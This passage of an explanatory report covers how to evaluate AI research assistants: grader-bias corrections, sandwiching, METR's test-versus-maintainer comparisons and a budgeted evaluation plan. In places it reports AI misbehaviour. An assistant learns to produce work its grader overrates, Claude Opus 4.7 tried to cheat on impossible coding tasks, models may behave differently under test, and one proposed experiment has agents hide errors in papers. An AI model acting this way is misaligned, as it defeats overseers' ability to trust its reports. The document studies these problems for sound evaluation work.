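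For research assistants, good papers may be even harder to find. None of Lee and colleagues' 135 submissions was valid, and they rejected both shadow papers. An evaluator with only bad papers can measure specificity but not sensitivity.

The correction can also mislead an evaluator who measures the two rates on one assistant's work and reuses them for another's. Suppose assistant A gets 40% of its papers right and assistant B gets 50% right. The grader has its usual rates on B's papers and passes 55% of them, so the formula correctly gives 50%. But A's bad papers are unusually convincing, and the grader fails only 60% of them. It therefore passes 60% of A's papers, and the formula gives 57%, which wrongly ranks A above B.

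In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions, one AI grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing the rates between models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations with a weak grader and a large difference in J between the two models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw scores. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model, which requires much of the expert labour that sharing the rates would have saved.

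### Correcting an average score

Another correction works for marks on a scale as well as for passes and fails. The evaluator has the AI grader mark everything and has experts mark a random sample of the same papers, then subtracts the grader's average error on that sample. If the grader's average is 0.62 overall, and on the sample it gives 0.60 where experts give 0.45, the corrected average is

0.62 − (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.47.

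The same result is also the experts' average plus an adjustment, 0.45 + (0.62 − 0.60). A more general version multiplies the adjustment by λ, a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader's marks correlate weakly with the experts', λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' 0.45. The method therefore works better with poor graders, and in Fiedler's simulations its confidence intervals stayed close to their stated reliability throughout. But it needs a new expert sample for each assistant.

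A correction based on expert grades for a sample of papers fails if the sample is unlike the rest. For example, experts may agree to read only the most promising papers. If the AI grader overrates weak papers more than strong ones, its error will be smaller on that sample than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

A small sample may also leave the estimate too uncertain to be useful. If the difference between the grader's mark and the expert's has a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 25 papers gives a margin of about 0.12 either way, so the 0.47 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.59. With 400 papers, the margin would be 0.03, but the experts would have done most of the work the grader was meant to save them.

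Both corrections treat the experts' grades as correct, so they estimate how experts would have graded all the papers, including any mistakes. They also correct only the total, so a team that learns that 29% of its assistant's papers are good, when the grader passed 40%, still doesn't know which ones to trust. If the developer then trains the assistant on the grader's marks, the assistant may learn to produce work that the grader overrates. The evaluator would then need a fresh expert sample, because the old one would understate the grader's errors.

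## Where each method is reliable, and how to choose

Correcting an AI grader against experts works only if the experts are right. In some research they can check a result in minutes, and in other research they disagree for years. Direct use is reliable only where someone can recognise a good result. Sandwiching is reliable only where an expert reference exists and the substitute resembles the real task. The better method therefore depends on the work that a team wants to give its assistant:

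| Kind of work | Direct use | Sandwiching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that people can check quickly, such as faster code | Reliable if the check covers everything that matters | Adds little | Direct use |
| Results that take months to judge, such as a new training method | Reliable in the end, but too slow for most decisions | Reliable if the test problems resemble the real ones | Finished research with hidden answers, then a few real projects |
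| Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies | Unreliable, because users may approve of wrong answers | Reliable only where experts agree and are right | Sandwiching in several fields |
| Rare failures, such as one invented result in 1,000 | Many trials, but users miss some failures | Known answers expose failures, but there are few trials | Tests that concentrate on risky situations |
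| Work beyond the best experts | Reliable only for results that are easy to verify | No expert reference | Extrapolation from smaller gaps in knowledge |

### Results that someone can check

If a team asks an assistant to make a script run faster, the team can time the script before and after and confirm that the output hasn't changed. The team would learn less from a sandwiching experiment, which would also take more work.

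The team has to measure the result, because users' impressions are a poor substitute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The staff may have been right, since an individual's output and a company's progress are different quantities, but nobody could have worked out the company's pace from their answers.

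When a result takes months to judge, the assistant may be obsolete before the evaluation is finished. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests testing the assistant on finished research that is newer than its training data. An evaluator could give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the middle of a project and compare how well the agent and human researchers continue from there. Or non-experts could try to solve problems from finished projects with the agent's help, using different ways of dividing and reviewing the work. That would be a sandwiching experiment in the field of interest rather than an analogous one. One weakness is that people tend to finish and document the projects that went well, so an agent would meet fewer dead ends than in real research.

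### Code that passes its tests

A quick check can miss much of what matters. METR has twice compared automatic tests of AI-written code with human judgement of the same code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do such tasks from scratch. But four is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing code were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance of finding no acceptable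 code in four random examples.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They weren't told which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns 34% approval into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

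METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. In practice, people often revise AI-written code themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects accepted most changes written with Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision.

Acceptance in real projects is an imperfect standard too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 changes proposed by AI agents and found that acceptance rates reflect both an agent's ability and how each project handles proposals. The maintainers in METR's study turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, so human judgment must account for some of the disagreement between tests and people.

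### Checking a proxy against real use

Automatic tests, stored test sets and sandwiching experiments are all *proxies*, which are easier measurements used in place of the one the evaluator cares about. To find out how far to trust a proxy, an evaluator can score several models both with the proxy and in real use, then compare the results.

The evaluator should first check whether both methods rank the models in the same order. With three models, the two rankings will match by chance one time in six, because there are only six possible orders. Five models have 120 possible orders, so a full match is much stronger evidence.

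METR's 2026 comparison includes enough detail to try this. For each model, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The last column is the first figure divided by the second:

| Model | Judged by automatic tests | Judged by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
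| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by both methods. Of the ten pairs of models, six are in the same order, three are reversed and one is tied by the maintainers' judgement. GPT-5 falls from second place by the tests to joint last by the maintainers' judgement, probably because its code was substantially less tidy than the Anthropic models' code. The tests would have been good enough to find the best model here, but not to choose between the others. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because the estimates are rough. Most of the tasks are similar in length, and METR had to extrapolate.

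An evaluator can't correct the test scores by dividing them all by the same number, because the tests overstated the models' performance by factors ranging from 2 to 20. The gap between test scores and approval also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a correction measured on one project could be badly wrong for another.

The check also has to be repeated for new models. Developers increasingly train models on automatically scored tasks, which could raise test scores faster than usefulness. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

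A newer comparison suggests that the gap is still large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used data that Google and OpenAI had published about their own work. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's benchmark times are for skilled people who may need up to ten times as long as a specialist in the task. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long. Naam is a commentator, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

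### Fuzzy tasks

An evaluator can't check a proxy against real use if nobody can judge the real results. People disagree about how much alignment research has this problem.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a measurement settles the matter, such as how well a model predicts text.
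- In "normal science", people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments.
- In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and, within alignment, work on threat models and overall safety strategies.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science, because experiments and mathematics eventually settle many disputes. He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to judge it when AI does it. Their record on conceptual research is much worse, and disagreements there can last indefinitely. He would therefore automate experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest, for example by running many experiments on oversight techniques.

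The weak point in this argument is that an experiment can run perfectly and measure the wrong thing. In the shadow evaluation on personas, for example, more experiments with the same circular measure would only have confirmed the agent's result. People can usually see such a flaw once someone points it out, but if neither the assistant nor its reviewers mention one, the team doesn't know whether there is none or everyone has missed it.

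*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is more pessimistic, for roughly this reason. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but the paper is concerned with those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment researchers eventually have to estimate how likely it is that a new model is secretly working against its developers. They can't safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm.
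2. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour in real use. Their judgement may be systematically wrong.
3. An assistant trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.
4. In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. In alignment, developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

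The paper also warns that correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it passes ten safety studies. A safe model always passes a study, and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten about once in 59,000 (3¹⁰) attempts, so the team can be almost certain that the model is safe. Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every model passes if it is false. An unsafe model then passes all ten about 10% of the time, so a model that passes them all has a 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, chance of being unsafe. A team that scores its assistant's findings one at a time would miss this error.

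Some evidence supports the paper's view that people judge fuzzy work badly. In Baig and colleagues' study, safety researchers' preferences between research proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance. Much less evidence supports the paper's claim that AI mistakes are harder to spot than human ones. The paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but evaluators caught those attempts, and the paper accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It proposes an experiment where one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team looks for them with an agent's help. Including errors made by people as well would show directly which kind reviewers miss more often.

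Recent results show that a fuzzy task isn't always hard to supervise when models do it poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the proposals useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Direct use was informative for the proposed evaluations because METR's staff could tell they were useless, but the danger the paper describes begins when the proposals look good.

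Carlsmith and the paper disagree mostly about how much of the work experiments can settle. Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, and the paper recommends sandwiching, which tests oversight on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. An evaluator can follow both by using sandwiching for the parts of a fuzzy task on which experts agree, without treating a good score as proof that the assistant can make the overall judgement. Even where experts agree, they may share a mistake. For example, a sandwiching experiment that used physicists of 1880 as the experts would have rewarded an assistant for saying that the aether exists.

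### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they happen only once in a thousand tasks, such as an agent deleting data or inventing a result that a whole project depends on. A test with no failures is weaker evidence that an agent avoids them than people tend to expect.

Suppose an assistant fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

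(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. A team that then gave the assistant 2,000 tasks could expect up to 20 failures.

*Protocol evaluations* points out that a simple test for rare failures would have to run longer than the real use. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about three times as many test trials as real tasks to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures over the whole period of use is below one.

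Roger proposes testing more of the situations where a serious failure is likely. Suppose an agent can destroy data only when it has permission to delete files, which is the case in 2% of its tasks. If it completes 300 such tasks without a failure, its failure rate on those tasks is at most about 1%, so its rate over all tasks is at most about 0.02%. An evaluator sampling from all tasks would need about 15,000 trials without a failure to establish the same limit. But the evaluator has to know where failures can occur, and a test full of risky situations may no longer resemble normal work.

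The rule also covers only failures that someone notices. If reviewers catch half of them, a clean record over 300 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Direct use provides far more trials than any experiment, but users may overlook many of the failures. If a model behaves differently when someone tests it, the test results are weaker evidence about real use, however many trials there are.

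### Work beyond the best experts

If an assistant knows more than every available expert, no one can provide the expert reference that sandwiching needs. Direct use still works for results that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a proof that software can check. For other results, Carlsmith suggests studying how the assistant behaves in fields where people can judge its output and working out how far that behaviour will carry over.

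An evaluator can better predict whether a protocol will work on tasks beyond the experts by running the same sandwiching experiment with supervisors of different skill. Suppose supervisors who know slightly less than the experts accept 10% of the assistant's wrong answers, those who know much less accept 20%, and beginners accept 40%. The protocol then depends heavily on what its supervisors know, so experts probably can't rely on it for work far beyond them. If all three groups accept about 10%, there is more reason to hope they can. Either way, the conclusion about work beyond the experts is still an extrapolation.

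Carlsmith adds that developers may not need to do this at first. An assistant that matches the best alignment researchers would already be very useful, and its work should be much easier to supervise than research beyond any human's ability.

### The two claims of 2024

The commenter under Roger's post claimed that using a model as a research assistant is a more reliable evaluation than sandwiching, which is true when people can check the results. METR's comparisons support this, since the maintainers found faults that the tests had missed, but they could do so because they can recognize good code. On fuzzy tasks, a team may prefer the assistant that is best at winning its approval. In that case, a sandwiching experiment with a sound expert reference is more reliable than the team's experience.

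The reply's claim that measuring capabilities should be easy looks weaker than it did in 2024. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks 12 hours long, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

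Capability is still easier to measure than supervision. For a question with a known answer, measuring capability requires only the model and the answer, while measuring supervision also requires people who don't know the answer.

### A plan for $100,000

An invented example shows how the methods can work together. A safety team has $100,000 and wants to know whether to replace its current assistant with one of two new ones. It also wants to know whether its researchers can check findings well enough to rely on them without repeating the experiments. It will tolerate at most 10% false findings.

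| Stage | Cost | What the team does | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | $25,000 | Scores all three assistants on 300 stored items | Neither new assistant leads by more than 5 points: keep the current one and stop |
| Test supervision | $35,000 | Has 40 outside researchers check the best assistant's findings | They accept over 40% of wrong findings: use the assistant only for work with quick checks |
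| Confirm | $40,000 | Completes four real projects and has reviewers recheck 20 accepted findings | Five or more are false: go back to repeating experiments |

In the first stage, writing and checking the items costs $22,500, as in the earlier example of a stored test set, which leaves $2,500 for running the models. If two assistants get different results on 60 of the 300 items (20%), the margin of error for the difference in their scores is about 1.96 × √60 ÷ 300, or 5 percentage points. If both new assistants pass and score within 5 points of each other, the team can't tell from the screen which is better and may as well take the cheaper one.

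For the second stage, the team hires 40 researchers from a neighbouring field for eight hours each at $100 an hour. This costs $32,000 and leaves $3,000 to prepare the material. Each person checks 16 findings, half of them wrong. Twenty people use the team's normal checks and the other 20 use a stricter procedure, so each group sees 160 wrong findings.

The 40% limit follows from the team's tolerance for false findings. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time and supervisors accept 90% of its correct findings. Out of 100 findings, they accept 72 correct ones. If no more than 10% of accepted findings may be false, they can accept at most 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which is 40%. A group that accepts 30% of wrong findings passes, because its margin of error is about 7 points. A group that accepts 36% might have a true rate above the limit. The true margins of error are somewhat wider, because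 each person judges several findings. If only the group with the stricter procedure passes, the team should adopt that procedure.

In the last stage, the team works on four questions it really wants answered, chosen so that reviewers can verify the findings within weeks. Each project costs $4,000 for computing and $6,000 for 40 hours of review. If 10% of accepted findings are false, the reviewers should find about two false ones among 20, and five or more only 4% of the time. Five false findings would therefore be good evidence that the second-stage result doesn't apply to the team's own research.

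Passing this stage is much weaker evidence. If 25% of the findings were false, the reviewers would still find four or fewer false ones 41% of the time. The real projects are more useful for exposing kinds of mistake that nobody thought to include in the stored items, such as answering the wrong question. If the reviewers find even one serious mistake of that sort, the team should return to the second stage with new examples of it.

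If the team cares more about speed than accuracy, it could spend the last $40,000 on a trial like METR's pilot with a fixed task. At $100 an hour for eight hours each, that would pay for 50 people, 25 using each assistant.

When a new model comes out, the team can reuse the stored items if they haven't leaked, but it has to repeat the supervision test with new people before relying on the model's findings.
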